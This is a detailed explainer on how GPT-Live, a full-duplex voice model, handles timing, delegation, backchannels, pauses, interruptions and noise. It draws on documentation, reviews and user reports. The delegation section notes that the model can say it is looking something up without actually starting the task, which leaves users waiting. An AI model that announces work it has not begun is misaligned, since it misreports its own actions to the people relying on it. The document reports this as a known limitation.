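| Input and output | Simultaneous | Simultaneous |
| Time step | 80 milliseconds | Unpublished, but "many times per second" |
| Form of the audio | Tokens | Tokens, of an unpublished kind |
| Silence | Generated in every frame | Unpublished, probably similar |
| What starts speech | A token in the text stream | Unpublished |
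| Latency | 160 milliseconds in theory, 200 in practice | Unpublished |
| Context | About 4 minutes of conversation | 128,000 tokens by default in the API |

OpenAI's developer documentation supports some of the resemblance to Moshi, since the details fit a model that moves forward one frame at a time. *Managing GPT-Live sessions* counts "audio tokens" toward the limit on how much of a conversation the model can hold. It also tells developers who want the assistant to speak first to keep sending audio, even silence, before the caller speaks. Moshi would need the same, because each step forward in time requires a frame from the user. New information from an application reaches GPT-Live at a certain point on the session's timeline, and confirmation of its arrival stays pending if the timeline stops.

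GPT-Live may generate silence as Moshi does, but OpenAI could also have built a model that produces audio only when it decides to speak, or one that alternates between short chunks of input and output, as TML-Interaction-Small does. A user would have trouble telling these designs apart.

### Keeping every frame on schedule

In a turn-based system, audio that arrived slightly late delayed the reply slightly, and users would rarely have noticed. Uberti and Malkani explain that GPT-Live needs every frame on schedule, because any delay can become an audible gap or distortion. A late frame from the user probably also makes it harder for the model to judge a pause, because the most recent sound is missing.

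OpenAI's main precaution was to keep other work separate from the audio. In an interview for InfoQ's *OpenAI Details GPT-Live’s Architecture for Continuous Stateful Voice Interaction* (2026), Uberti, the company's head of realtime AI, summarized this as "the voice must flow". The live path only runs the voice model and carries audio to and from it. Searching, using tools and saving the conversation happen on a separate path, and the live path never waits for them. If a restaurant's booking system takes ten seconds to respond, the result is ten seconds late, but the model can still say "mhm" on time.

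The engineers also rewrote the software that handles the live path, replacing Python with Go. Uberti and Malkani report that the new system's 95th percentile for frame delivery matched the old system's median. The old system performed at that level or better about half the time, and the new one did so about 95% of the time. The engineers kept WebRTC, a widely used technology for live calls, for the connection to the user's device. When data arrives late, WebRTC can stretch the audio slightly to cover the gap and then play it a little faster to catch up.

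OpenAI's revised procedure for opening a WebRTC connection, WARP, cuts the network round trips needed before audio flows from the usual six to one. If each round trip lasts 100 milliseconds, that would save half a second between tapping the button and being heard. A second change, Instant Connect, settles the connection's parameters ahead of time, so a session can start with a single packet.

A model that listens continuously also takes up computing capacity continuously. Uberti told InfoQ that each session reserves capacity on its assigned copy of the model, so a minute of silence from the user takes up about as much capacity as a minute of speech. OpenAI's developer pricing reflects this, at five cents per minute for the voice model regardless of who is speaking.

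According to the system card, OpenAI's safety checks examine both sides of the conversation as it unfolds and can steer the model's reply, interrupt it or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. GPT-Live may therefore stop mid-sentence because of a safety check, even if the user is silent.

### Replacing the model during a conversation

A model's context is everything it can take into account at a given moment: its instructions, the conversation so far and, for GPT-Live, the audio tokens. The context grows throughout a call, including during silence if GPT-Live represents silence as tokens. Moshi was trained with a context of 3,000 frames, or four minutes. ChatGPT users can talk for much longer, so OpenAI needed a way to shorten the context without stopping the conversation.

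Shortening the context takes time. The system has to summarize the older parts, and the model then has to process the shortened context from the beginning because its stored intermediate results no longer apply. To avoid an audible pause, OpenAI prepares a second copy of the model. The first copy keeps talking while the second loads the shortened context and catches up with the conversation. The system switches to the second copy once it is ready. OpenAI uses the same procedure when it needs to take a server out of service.

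*Managing GPT-Live sessions* gives figures for the API, which may differ from those in ChatGPT. The switch happens when the context is more than 90% full, at about 115,000 tokens. The new copy receives the original instructions and at most 8,192 tokens of history, made up of recent messages and, if available, a summary of older ones. OpenAI warns developers that this may drop details and advises them to store important facts elsewhere.

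The switch may also affect the timing of replies. Over a long conversation, a model could adapt to a user who pauses often, since those pauses are in its context. If the history passed to the new copy is text, as the word "messages" suggests, the new copy would lack those pauses and have to adapt again. OpenAI has not said whether GPT-Live adapts to individual speakers or whether users notice any change after a switch.

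### Delegation: what happens while another model works

When a question needs a web search, longer reasoning or an action such as a booking, GPT-Live's voice model passes it to another model in the background. OpenAI calls this delegation. At launch, the background model was GPT-5.5. Subscribers could choose how long it reasoned, while GPT-Live-1 mini always used the fast version, GPT-5.5 Instant.

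The voice model starts a delegation by generating a special token, according to OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live*. OpenAI warns developers that a spoken promise such as "I'm checking that" does not confirm that any work has begun. The model can therefore say it is looking something up without generating the token, which leaves the user waiting for a result that will never arrive.

OpenAI has tried to keep the wait for the background model short. When a voice conversation begins, the system opens a session with the background model and loads the conversation into it, so that this setup does not delay the first request. It keeps the session open for later requests. Uberti and Malkani also adjusted how much the background model reasons and how often it calls tools. They acknowledge that the voice model can keep the exchange moving only briefly and "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response", but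 they do not say how long delegations usually take.

By default, the voice model gives a spoken acknowledgment at the start of the wait, such as "Let me see what's free." This lets the user know that an answer is coming, which matters because people tend to hear a long silence as reluctance. Some applications work better without these remarks. A developer who runs the background model can delay the acknowledgment, by 800 milliseconds in OpenAI's example, and cancel it within that time by sending the voice model an empty update.

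Developers can also send the voice model two kinds of information during the wait. The model should use the first kind only if it becomes relevant. In OpenAI's example, an appointment assistant receives the note "Checking Thursday availability. No appointment has been booked." The model can then answer correctly if the user asks whether the appointment is settled. The second kind, such as a confirmation that the appointment is on Thursday at two, is for the model to say aloud, usually in its own words.

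The result may arrive while the user is talking about something else. The voice model must then either interrupt or wait for an opening. OpenAI has not described a rule for this, so the model presumably relies on the same continuous decision-making it uses in the rest of the conversation.

Interrupting GPT-Live stops its voice but not its background work. If the user in the restaurant example says "wait", the assistant may fall silent while the booking still goes through. If she says "eight people, actually", the voice model has to delegate the correction, and the application has to discard any result for a table of six. The booking can also succeed without the user hearing about it, if she starts talking before the assistant has told her. OpenAI advises developers to test separately whether an action was completed and whether the user heard about it.

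Delegation also brings back a weakness of Standard Voice Mode. In the API, the background model doesn't automatically receive the user's audio and usually works from text, so it can't hear hesitation or tone. OpenAI's migration guide gives the example of an assistant that must recognize an answering machine's beep. GPT-Live receives the sound, but the developer has to send the audio separately to any other model that needs it. The loss affects fewer replies than in 2023, because the voice model handles ordinary conversation itself and still has the audio when it words the final answer.

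Other developers have combined a fast speaking model with a slower one. TML-Interaction-Small has a background model for reasoning. Moshi-RAG, a 2026 research project, lets a Moshi-type model retrieve information while the conversation continues. *Context Spanning* (2026) proposes a general framework for communication between full-duplex speech models and outside language models.

### Turning overlapping speech into messages

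The voice model doesn't need turns, but other parts of ChatGPT do. The chat window displays a conversation as a series of messages, and some of OpenAI's analytics and safety systems process one message at a time. A server therefore has to divide the continuous, partly overlapping speech into messages.

According to Uberti and Malkani, the server uses partial transcripts and timing to infer who has the floor as people speak, and it builds a list of messages. The newest message is provisional, so its words, timing and even speaker can change as more audio arrives. When one speaker has held the floor long enough, the server makes the message final. The chat window shows the provisional version because it can correct text already on the screen, while the analytics systems wait for the final version.

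This is turn detection again, with a similar trade-off. Finalizing messages too early produces fragments in an unstable order, while waiting too long delays the transcript and the features that depend on it. The server's mistakes do not affect the live conversation, however. A misplaced boundary makes the transcript harder to read but does not cause the assistant to interrupt anyone.

Brief acknowledgments such as "mm hmm" usually don't get their own message. If GPT-Live said "mm hmm" during the pause in the restaurant booking and the server treated it as a message, the transcript would contain three messages: "Book a table for", "Mm hmm" and "six people". This would split the request and make it look as if the assistant had taken a turn when it had only shown that it was listening. A more substantial remark, such as "They're closed on Monday", often gets its own message, even if the user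 was talking at the time. When the user speaks during one of the assistant's replies, the server tries to keep the reply readable as a whole.

The chat transcript is therefore a poor record of GPT-Live's timing. It probably omits some acknowledgments and may show overlapping speech as an orderly exchange, so measuring either one requires the audio.

Developers receive more detailed data and have to divide it into turns themselves. The API sends each speaker's words as short fragments with approximate start and end times, such as "What is" from 1,000 to 1,200 milliseconds. If the assistant says "Sure" while the caller is talking, OpenAI suggests displaying it separately and continuing to add to the caller's text. OpenAI's documents are not entirely consistent about whether developers also get turn boundaries. The September announcement says that GPT-Live-1 "natively supports turn detection"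 for applications that need explicit boundaries, but *Managing GPT-Live sessions* states that no event in the transcript marks a completed turn.

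## Acknowledgments, thinking pauses and silence on request

During the user's turn, GPT-Live can make a short sound, stay silent or start a reply. Advanced Voice Mode could not choose among these, because its turn detector determined when it replied. OpenAI promised that GPT-Live would say "mhmm" while the user talked, wait while the user thought, and stay quiet for as long as requested. All three behaviors depend on the model's judgment, and an error in any of them can make it speak when the user wanted to continue.

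### "Mhmm", "yeah" and "got it"

OpenAI said at launch that the model acknowledges what users say "so you know it's following along". Voice users can't see a listener nod, so a sound is the most direct sign of attention they can get. With Advanced Voice Mode, users who talked for a minute without a break heard nothing until they stopped. Experiments on human conversation suggest that speakers explain things less efficiently when this feedback is missing or late.

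*我想跟AI说话了！奥特曼被GPT-Live圈粉，网友吵翻* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元), describes a launch demonstration in which a user asked ChatGPT to check the date of a meeting and look up the weather and traffic on the way there. He kept adding requests while it worked, and the model said "mm" and "OK" as he went and kept track of them all. These acknowledgments let the user move on to the next request without waiting for a full reply to the last one. They don't prove that the model has understood, just as "I'm checking that" doesn't prove that a search has begun.

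Whether an acknowledgment helps depends largely on its timing. In the conversation about trains, Ben says "mhm" 1.7 seconds in, while Ana is still talking, and she carries on. If he said it at 3.3 seconds, just as she resumes after her pause, it would overlap with "leaves at six", and she might well stop to find out whether he wanted to say something. A model could easily make this mistake. With Moshi's practical latency of 200 milliseconds, an "mhm" generated at 3.1 seconds to fill the silence would be heard at 3.3, and at 3.1 seconds the model would have had no way to detect that Ana was about to continue.

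The choice of word matters too. "Mhmm" signals only attention, "got it" signals understanding, and "yeah" can be an answer. If a user says "Do you think I should take the job" and hesitates before adding "or wait until spring?", a "yeah" in the hesitation is meant to show that the model is listening, but she could take it as advice to accept the job. The model therefore has to identify what the user is doing, such as asking a question, as well as whether she has finished her sentence.

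Laughter is riskier still. When the programmer Simon Willison tried a preview version in the iPhone app in the weeks before launch, the model kept interrupting him to laugh at things he had not meant as jokes, which he found "rude and condescending". After rereading his transcripts, he concluded that the laughter had probably been triggered by a string of questions about where owls go before dusk, such as "The owls exist, right? Are they hiding in holes?" He reported the problem to OpenAI. As far as he could tell, the company made some changes and the laughter became less likely.

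The remark about owls might have confused the model because "The owls exist, right?" sounds like mock doubt, and a friend might have laughed at it. The remark is also a run of short questions, each complete in itself, so a listener could reasonably come in at several points. The timing of the laugh may have been defensible even though the model misread his tone. An unneeded "mhmm" is easy to ignore because it would suit almost any sentence, whereas a laugh implies an opinion of what the speaker has just said.

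Willison's account is the most specific of the early complaints, but he may have had to match the laugh to the remark partly from memory, because ChatGPT's transcripts can omit brief sounds. He also noticed the improvement while using the product himself and did not test the two versions side by side. Despite the bug, he called the new model very impressive, and his longest conversation with it lasted an hour.

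Other complaints concerned how often the model interjected. Xinzhiyuan (新智元) reported on comments under a short OpenAI film in which a woman knits and chats with ChatGPT, and a friend later joins in. Some commenters asked why the AI kept interrupting people. Others replied that this was normal for a full-duplex model, and that the model was clearly smarter than Advanced Voice Mode and better at keeping up. Xinzhiyuan sided with neither group, observing that whether an "mm" comes across as empathy or impatience depends on its timing, which people sometimes misjudge too.

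A day earlier, the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体) had published *OpenAI的新语音模型，先把用户烦到了* ("OpenAI's new voice model began by annoying its users") under the byline Zimu AI. It described opinion as polarized, with some people seeing great potential, particularly for programming by voice, but many finding the frequent responses tiresome. Both articles reproduced the comments as screenshots, without naming the commenters in the text or estimating how many people agreed with them.

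TMTPost's article appeared at 10:16 a.m. Beijing time on 9 July, when it was still the evening of 8 July in California. OpenAI had begun the rollout only that day, and it was expected to take several days to reach everyone. Many of the people complaining had probably heard only OpenAI's own recordings, and those who commented on the film were reacting to an advertisement. On 9 July, TechRadar's *I've spent hours with ChatGPT's new voice mode and am already impressed* reported that OpenAI had acknowledged some early bugs, so some of what the first users heard may not have lasted.

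The irritation has at least three possible causes, and the comments don't distinguish between them. The acknowledgments may have come at the wrong moments, there may have been too many, or some people may not want a machine to say "mhmm" at all. Better timing would help only in the first case, and it would have to be very good if the model acknowledged people often. At one acknowledgment every six seconds, a user who talked for five minutes would hear fifty. If one in twenty came at a bad moment, the model would interrupt her two or three times.

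By August, at least one reviewer found the acknowledgments unobtrusive. Engadget's *How to use ChatGPT's new, more natural Voice Mode for conversations* described an occasional "mhmm" or "yeah", much like a person's. OpenAI may have made them less frequent by then, or the reviewer may have minded them less than the July commenters did.

A user who dislikes the acknowledgments has to tell the model. OpenAI's help page, which now covers the GPT-Live-1.1 models released in October, describes no switch for them, and ChatGPT's preset personalities don't apply to GPT-Live. Users can ask for a different response style, but only within a single conversation, so someone who never wants to hear "mhmm" may have to repeat the request each time.

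### Waiting through a thinking pause

OpenAI said that ChatGPT "now waits instead of jumping in and interrupting" when the user pauses to think. Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) listed this among the main improvements. In Advanced Voice Mode, by contrast, ChatGPT often started talking when a user went quiet to think of a reply, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s ‘smartest voice model ever’ is rolling out to everyone today*.

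For some people this made the older mode almost unusable. In *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user with ADHD wrote that ChatGPT tended to interrupt after even a one-second pause, which made them lose the thought. This user could no longer do the daily spoken "brain dumps" they had relied on to work through problems. A language learner had the same trouble because they paused often when speaking a foreign language. So did a self-described slow speaker, who chose words carefully because the wording could affect the answer. Another user with ADHD wrote that they and ChatGPT constantly interrupted each other. ChatGPT sometimes mistook the resulting fragments for violations of the terms of use.

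Several of them wanted the older Standard Voice Mode back. It was slow to reply, but it let users hold down a button while they talked and release it when they had finished, so they could pause for as long as they liked. In Advanced Voice Mode, the detector determined when a turn ended. One user got around this by typing "hi" before starting a voice conversation, which at the time made ChatGPT use Standard Voice Mode.

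The thread isn't evidence of how common the interruptions were, but developers knew the problem too. Tom Shapland's conference talk *Why ChatGPT Keeps Interrupting You* (2025) began with a patient who calls a dental practice and hangs up when its voice assistant interrupts, after which the dentist stops paying the developer. Shapland called interruptions "the biggest problem in voice AI agents right now", according to the transcript published by AI Engineer, the conference organizer. His remedy was to consider the conversational context and the sound of the speaker's voice as well as the silence.

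GPT-Live has access to both. The invented examples below show how they can help the model judge a silence. In each, the user is comparing two poster designs.

| What the user says before going quiet | Main cue | Likely meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I think the second one is" | The grammar is unfinished | She is looking for a word |
| "I think the second one is better, um" | A filler follows a complete sentence | She wants to add something |
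| "I think the second one is better", with the pitch held level | The intonation is unfinished | She probably wants to add something |
| "I think the second one is better", with the pitch falling | Grammar and intonation are both complete | She has probably finished |

The earlier conversation can outweigh all of these cues. If the assistant had asked which design she preferred and why, even the last version would answer only half the question, and a patient listener would wait for the rest. There would be little reason to wait if it had asked only which design she preferred.

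Each cue can also mislead. A person may say "um" because she is stuck and would welcome a suggestion. A language learner may use the intonation of her first language, or leave a sentence unfinished because she doesn't know how to finish it. OpenAI said at launch that it had optimized GPT-Live for some of ChatGPT's most popular languages and that the model could be less fluent in others. It did not say whether the model is also worse at recognizing pauses in those languages, but that would not be surprising, since the cues differ between languages.

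Long pauses are hard for a more basic reason. As a silence continues, it becomes more likely that the user has finished, whatever she said before it. Let *q* be the probability, judged from her words and intonation, that she has finished, and let *S*(*t*) be the share of thinking pauses that last longer than *t* seconds. If she is still silent after *t* seconds, the probability that she has finished is

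*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *S*(*t*)).

Suppose she stops after "I think the second one is". Because the sentence is unfinished, *q*, the initial probability that she has given up on it and is waiting for help, is only 5%. Suppose also that one thinking pause in ten lasts longer than three seconds and one in a hundred longer than six. The probability that she is waiting for help then rises to 34% after three seconds of silence and 84% after six. A sensible listener would be inclined to speak at that point, and would be wrong about one time in six.

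GPT-Live may not explicitly calculate anything like this, and the figures are only illustrative. But any listener who learns from ordinary conversation will tend to treat a long silence as an invitation to speak. A model that uses grammar and intonation well can therefore be much better at waiting through pauses of a second or two, but may still interrupt someone who thinks for ten seconds at a time.

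Reviewers were mostly pleased with how GPT-Live handled pauses. Engadget's reviewer, who normally prefers typing, had several long conversations with it and wrote that it "no longer cuts you off mid-sentence". During longer questions, the reviewer almost felt that the model could anticipate what was coming next. In *HOW TO*, a newsletter guide to ChatGPT Voice, jjtechish reported being able to trail off, go quiet to think and change direction halfway through a sentence. jjtechish had also rambled and "brain-dumped" to it several times, which the forum user with ADHD had been unable to do with Advanced Voice Mode. ZDNET's reviewer also found that it waited through pauses more naturally and interrupted less than the older modes, according to a summary in AInauten's *I tested ChatGPT's Live Voice upgrade, and it almost felt human*.

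These reports agree and come from people who were not working for OpenAI, but they are still impressions. None of the reviewers reported how long their pauses were or how often the model misjudged one, and a fluent speaker in a quiet room could use the model for hours without pausing for ten seconds. The language-tutoring company Speak, whose users pause far more, also reported fewer interruptions than with turn-based systems.

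OpenAI is more cautious than Engadget. It says on its help page that "interruptions can still happen" and lists long pauses among the causes, along with background noise and audio from another speaker. It recommends headphones, a quieter place, a higher device volume and, on iPhones, the Voice Isolation setting. These all deal with sound, so they would do little for a user in a silent room who needs longer to think.

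### Staying silent until called on

A user who knows she will need a lot of time can ask for it in advance. OpenAI said without qualification in its launch announcement, "If you ask it to stay quiet and listen, it will."

Users had tried the same thing with Advanced Voice Mode, without much success. The person who started the *Feature Request* thread had told ChatGPT many times, in specific terms, not to interrupt, but it made no difference. Another user changed the custom instructions so that ChatGPT would reply only when directly addressed, but during a test it said aloud, "Silently waiting to be asked to speak…"

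The user admitted this was funny, but it was probably close to the best the model could do, because the turn detector triggered a reply at every long pause regardless of the instructions.

Another user in the thread made use of this limitation by telling ChatGPT at the start that he would need a long time, and that it should respond only with "is there anything more?" until he said he was done. It still spoke at every pause, but because the question was always the same, he could ignore it and keep composing his next sentence. He called this a huge improvement, although after a while the model would stop following the instruction and move on. Two other users asked for a keyword that would end their turn, such as "Go ahead, ChatGPT". One of them called this the reverse of saying "Alexa" to Amazon's assistant, because the word would come after the request.

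GPT-Live comes close to offering such a keyword. At the launch demonstration TechRadar attended, an OpenAI employee asked the model not to reply until he spoke to it directly again, and it waited. He then called on it by saying "Hey Chat", since it doesn't officially have a name. TechRadar's writer thought this worked quite well, but he had watched OpenAI's staff do it and did not report trying it himself.

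A conventional voice assistant listens for a fixed phrase such as "Hey Siri". GPT-Live has to determine from ordinary speech whether the user is addressing it, which is more flexible but leaves more room for error. It should respond to "Chat, what do you think?" but not to "I had a chat with Maria about this" or "I should ask ChatGPT to check these numbers later", although these also contain the word "chat". Users who are thinking aloud also ask themselves questions. "So where was I?" has the grammar and intonation of a completed turn and would call for an answer if the user had not asked for silence.

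In ordinary conversation, a listener can reasonably become more willing to speak as a pause gets longer. Once the user has asked the model to wait, the length of the pause should no longer matter, because she doesn't want a reply until she asks for one, even if she has finished her thought.

A silence the user requests could last a long time. In ten minutes, a model that works in Moshi's 80-millisecond frames decides 7,500 times whether to speak. With an error rate of 0.14% per frame, it would stay silent through most three-second pauses but almost certainly break a ten-minute silence. Even at one error in 100,000 frames, it would break about 7% of ten-minute silences. These figures are only a rough guide to how much harder long silences are, because a real model's errors would cluster around particular sounds and phrases.

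OpenAI is less confident on its help page than in the launch announcement. It suggests asking Live to stay silent at the start of the conversation, for example by saying "Wait until I ask you to respond", but warns that long pauses, background speech or other sounds "may still cause Live to respond". This is probably because the request is only one of many inputs that affect when the model responds, whereas the old hold-to-talk button physically determined when the turn ended.

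The suggested wording leaves unclear whether "mhmm" counts as a response. Someone working through a problem aloud might welcome an occasional sign that the model is still listening, but someone rehearsing a speech probably wouldn't. A more explicit request, such as "Don't make any sound until I say your name", would remove the ambiguity, though the model might still not follow it.

The model may also lose a request to stay silent during a long monologue. When a long API session moves to a new copy of the model, a request spoken at the beginning carries over only if the shortened history includes it. If ChatGPT works the same way, the model could start replying again because it no longer has a record of the request.

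Muting the microphone would keep the model from picking up a passing conversation, but it would also cut off the user's speech, and the model might treat the silence as a long pause. For someone who wants to record a long thought before getting any answer, OpenAI offers Dictation, a separate feature that turns a recording into text for the user to edit and send. Like the old button, it lets the user decide when she has finished, but there is no live conversation, so the model doesn't say "mhmm" while she talks.

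## Interruptions, speaking pace and background noise

The user's microphone stays open while GPT-Live talks, so it picks up acknowledgments, coughs and conversations with other people as well as attempts to interrupt. Advanced Voice Mode treated most of these alike, because any speech it detected normally ended the reply. GPT-Live can respond to each one differently, but it first has to determine what the sound was and whom it was for.

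### When the user talks over a reply

Suppose a user is letting the air out of a radiator while her friend Sam is in the room. ChatGPT has said "Turn the key a quarter turn to the left and hold a cloth under the" when the microphone picks up one of these sounds.

| Sound | What the user is doing | Suitable response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Yeah" | Showing that she is following | Keep talking |
| A cough | Coughing | Keep talking |
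| "Sam, can you pass me that cloth?" | Talking to Sam | Keep talking, or pause until she is done |
| "Wait" | Asking for time | Stop and stay quiet |
| "Left as I'm facing it?" | Asking about this step | Stop, answer, then go back to the cloth |
| "Actually, mine takes a screwdriver" | Correcting an assumption | Stop and give different instructions |

OpenAI's turn-based API handles all six the same way. According to OpenAI's *Realtime conversations*, it detects the user's speech, cancels the reply and starts a new one. This suits the question and the correction. It only partly suits "Wait", because the API stops the reply but starts a new one as soon as the detector has measured enough silence. The first three sounds need no reply. Even the cough can trigger this process, because the default detector uses the audio's volume to find the start of speech, according to OpenAI's reference manual.

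If the "yeah" lasts 0.3 seconds, the default silence threshold of 0.5 seconds and a response time of 0.3 seconds bring the break in the explanation to 1.1 seconds. The explanation then has to resume as a new reply.

A turn-based model generates speech faster than the user hears it, so when an interruption cancels a reply, part of it usually hasn't been played. The API deletes that part from the conversation, so the model can answer a question like "what was that last thing?" without referring to words the user never heard. A detector that registers only the presence of speech can't distinguish "Wait" from speech that isn't meant to interrupt. Developers can turn off automatic cancelling, but then "Wait" won't stop the reply either, unless their own software cancels it.

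GPT-Live has more information, such as the user's words and tone and the fact that it was in the middle of an instruction, but recognizing a word takes time. If "wait" lasts 0.3 seconds and the model takes another 0.2 seconds to react, which is Moshi's practical latency, the user hears half a second of unwanted speech, or two or three syllables. A model that stopped at the first sound would avoid this, but it would also stop whenever the user said "yeah".

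The model can keep talking until it's clear that the user is interrupting. If the user says "Yeah, but mine takes a screwdriver", it can continue through the "yeah" and stop at "but".

OpenAI warns developers that instructions can encourage GPT-Live to yield but can't precisely control when it stops, and that it may keep speaking briefly after an interruption. OpenAI recommends testing short interjections such as "stop" as well as longer requests. The old rule was better in this one respect, because software cut off the sound once the detector fired. A developer who needs guaranteed silence from GPT-Live still has to control the playback separately.

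*Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) tested five other voice systems on four kinds of simulated overlap: an interruption, an acknowledgment, a remark to someone else and speech in the background. Some systems responded quickly to whatever the user said, while the others kept talking and filtered out overlapping sounds.

A model that always stops will handle every real interruption but fail the other three cases, and a model that never stops will do the reverse. Either one gets some cases right without distinguishing real interruptions from the rest. An unneeded stop only wastes a second or two, but a model that keeps talking after the user says "Wait" may leave her with water on her floor.

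The remark to Sam is harder to score than the others. *JoyAI-Talker* (2026), a paper on another full-duplex voice model, treats continuing to speak as the correct response when a user turns to someone else with words like "Hey Grandma". That keeps the model from answering a question meant for another person. But a user who is talking to Sam is probably not listening to ChatGPT, and she may miss the next instruction. A human helper would often pause briefly, and a model that did the same might be more useful even if it lost points on the test.

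OpenAI's recommended starting instructions for developers tell the model to stop speaking and listen when the user interrupts, but they don't define an interruption. In one of the company's more detailed examples, a brief "mm-hmm" from the user means "keep going". Another example lets the model say something like "sure" as it stops, but tells it to stop silently when the user says "stop" or "wait", corrects an important detail, describes an urgent problem or wants to end the conversation. It also tells the model not to resume an answer that the user has replaced. OpenAI has not published the instructions that ChatGPT itself uses.

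Misinterpreting a short word can do more harm than interrupting the conversation. OpenAI points out in its migration guide that "yes" may confirm an appointment, acknowledge a question or refer to an earlier suggestion. If a caller says "yes" to show she is listening while an assistant reads out a time, a system that treats the word as confirmation could book the appointment. ChatGPT guards against this on the web and on phones by requiring users to approve actions on the screen, not by voice, when approval is needed.

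Two early users found ChatGPT easy to interrupt. Engadget's reviewer no longer had to wait awkwardly for it to finish, and jjtechish also described interrupting it mid-answer. Neither reported testing whether it keeps talking through a cough or an "uh-huh", which is a harder problem. OpenAI says on its help page that ChatGPT "should follow the latest part of the conversation", but that overlapping speech, background noise, network conditions and microphone settings can affect what it hears.

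Advanced Voice Mode sometimes stopped speaking for no apparent reason. In the *Feature Request* thread, an iPhone 16 user reported that replies broke off as if someone had spoken, even in a quiet room. The transcript sometimes recorded these breaks as seemingly random text. The detector may have picked up ChatGPT's own voice from the loudspeaker, but the user had the same trouble with wired headphones, which makes an echo less likely. Advanced Voice Mode ended its reply whenever it detected speech, so a single false detection was enough to cut it off. GPT-Live doesn't have that rule, though it could still mistake a stray sound for an interruption. Its help page has an entry for users who wonder why it stops speaking.

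### When GPT-Live talks over the user

Advanced Voice Mode interrupted people only by accident, whereas GPT-Live can start speaking in the middle of a user's sentence on purpose.

Live translation depends on listening and speaking at the same time. A turn-based model has to wait for the speaker to finish, so a one-minute speech takes about two minutes with its translation. A full-duplex model can begin after the first phrase and finish a few seconds after the speaker does. It still can't translate word by word. In the German sentence "Ich habe den Schlüssel gestern meiner Schwester gegeben" ("I gave my sister the key yesterday"), the main verb comes last. An interpreter who starts the English too early has to guess the verb, but always waiting for the end of the sentence puts them further behind.

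OpenAI gives developers instructions for using the model as an interpreter. The model should translate phrases as they arrive, translate each one only once, and continue after a pause from the next untranslated word instead of starting again. It should also translate questions and commands instead of responding to them, so it would translate "What time is it?" without answering. These rules suggest that the model can make the mistakes they are meant to prevent. Repetition is a particular risk for a model that keeps receiving new audio while it is still processing earlier audio.

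When the model acts as an interpreter, it talks while the user is still speaking, but this overlap isn't an interruption because she is meant to carry on. In one of OpenAI's examples for developers, the model is a debating partner and is meant to interrupt. It should raise a short objection as soon as the user's claim is clear, without waiting for a pause, and a skeptical "Hmm" doesn't count as the objection. If the user says "stop" or asks to finish, the model has to stop talking and let her complete the point before it answers.

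For more ordinary uses, OpenAI suggests telling the model to interrupt only when this "materially improves the exchange", for instance by preventing a major misunderstanding. That could save time if, for example, a user starts planning a trip around the wrong date. But people often correct themselves. If the model interrupts after "My appointment is on Thursday", it may cut off "no, sorry, Friday" and tell the user something they already know.

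Whether an interruption is welcome also depends on the person. OpenAI's guide includes a character that may laugh while a friend is still telling a funny story. Similar laughter annoyed Willison, who had not asked for it. The help page doesn't mention a setting that turns off deliberate interruptions, so users have to ask ChatGPT not to interrupt in each conversation, as they do with acknowledgments.

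### Speaking speed and the length of the gaps

Users can ask ChatGPT to speak more slowly. Paying users of Advanced Voice Mode could already do this, so GPT-Live's advantage is mainly that the request can take effect sooner. In a turn-based system, the request ended the reply, and the slower speech came in a new one. GPT-Live can hear the request while it is talking and could, in principle, slow down mid-sentence.

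"Slow down" can mean several things, though. A 30-word instruction takes 12 seconds at 150 words per minute. The model could stretch it to 24 seconds by speaking every word at half speed, or by keeping its normal speed and adding four three-second pauses. Someone learning English probably needs the slower words, while someone copying down a list needs the pauses.

OpenAI's guide for developers gives an example of slow speech that asks for about half the usual speed and tells the model to lengthen its syllables, with only brief pauses between sentences. If the model goes silent for long in the middle of a reply, the user may think it has finished and start talking. The guide's example of fast speech asks for rapid, connected articulation and very short pauses.

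How long the model waits before replying is separate from how fast it speaks. OpenAI calls this patience and says it is "about when to respond, not just speaking slowly". A model that speaks slowly can still cut people off. Each request below would change one thing for the user at the radiator.

| Request | What should change |
| --- | --- |
| "Talk more slowly" | The length of the syllables |
| "Pause after each step" | The silences within a reply |
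| "Give me longer before you answer" | The gap between her turn and the reply |
| "One step at a time, and wait until I say it's done" | How much the model says before she takes a turn |

The last request is probably the most useful to her, because no fixed pause would fit both turning a key and waiting for the water. OpenAI tells developers they can instruct the model to wait for a listener's cues or while a caller works through each step. A ChatGPT user can ask for the same thing, but as with any spoken request, the model may misjudge when she is done.

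OpenAI says that ChatGPT users can ask for faster or slower speech but that "precise playback-speed controls are not currently available". Users can't select 1.25 times the normal speed, as they could in a podcast app. They have to say something like "a bit faster", listen to the result and ask again if necessary. The speed may also drift back. OpenAI's examples for developers tell the model to hold its pace through the final sentence, which suggests that it doesn't always do so.

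OpenAI doesn't explain why there is no such control, but a full-duplex design would make one awkward. A model that works frame by frame, as Moshi does, produces about one second of speech per second. Playing it 1.5 times as fast would use up the audio before more was ready. Playing it at half speed would put the user behind the model. After ten seconds she would have heard only five seconds of speech, and if she said "Wait", the model would already have moved on to instructions she hadn't heard. The turn-based API can offer an exact speed because it applies the setting to finished audio. With GPT-Live, it makes more sense for the model to generate slower speech than to slow the playback.

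### Traffic, nearby voices and remarks to other people

At launch, OpenAI said ChatGPT had become better at focusing on the user's voice amid "passing traffic or nearby conversations". Nearby conversations are a different and much harder problem than traffic.

Traffic is mostly a low, continuous rumble, so software can measure it while nobody is speaking and subtract much of it from the recording. A voice at the next table is harder to remove because it covers the same frequencies as the user's voice and has a similar rhythm. A filter that removed it by its general sound would remove the user's voice too. Words spoken nearby can also fit into what the user is saying. If she says "Book a table for" and a stranger says "two", the microphone picks up what sounds like a single, sensible request.

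Even a perfect noise filter would not show whether the user is talking to ChatGPT. When she says "Sam, can you pass me that cloth?", her voice is close and clear, so there is nothing to remove. The model has to infer from the name and the request that she is talking to someone else. Conversely, if a bus drowns out the first word of "Don't turn it yet", the model may correctly identify who is being addressed but take the instruction to mean the opposite. *JoyAI-Talker* also separates these two problems, listing remarks to other people as a test of identifying the addressee and distant speech as a test of resisting acoustic interference.

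OpenAI gave developers audio filters and an adjustable activation threshold for turn-based models, but these tools dealt only with the acoustic part of the problem. Loudness doesn't show whom a speaker is addressing, because the remark to Sam is as loud as a remark to ChatGPT, and could be louder if Sam is across the room.

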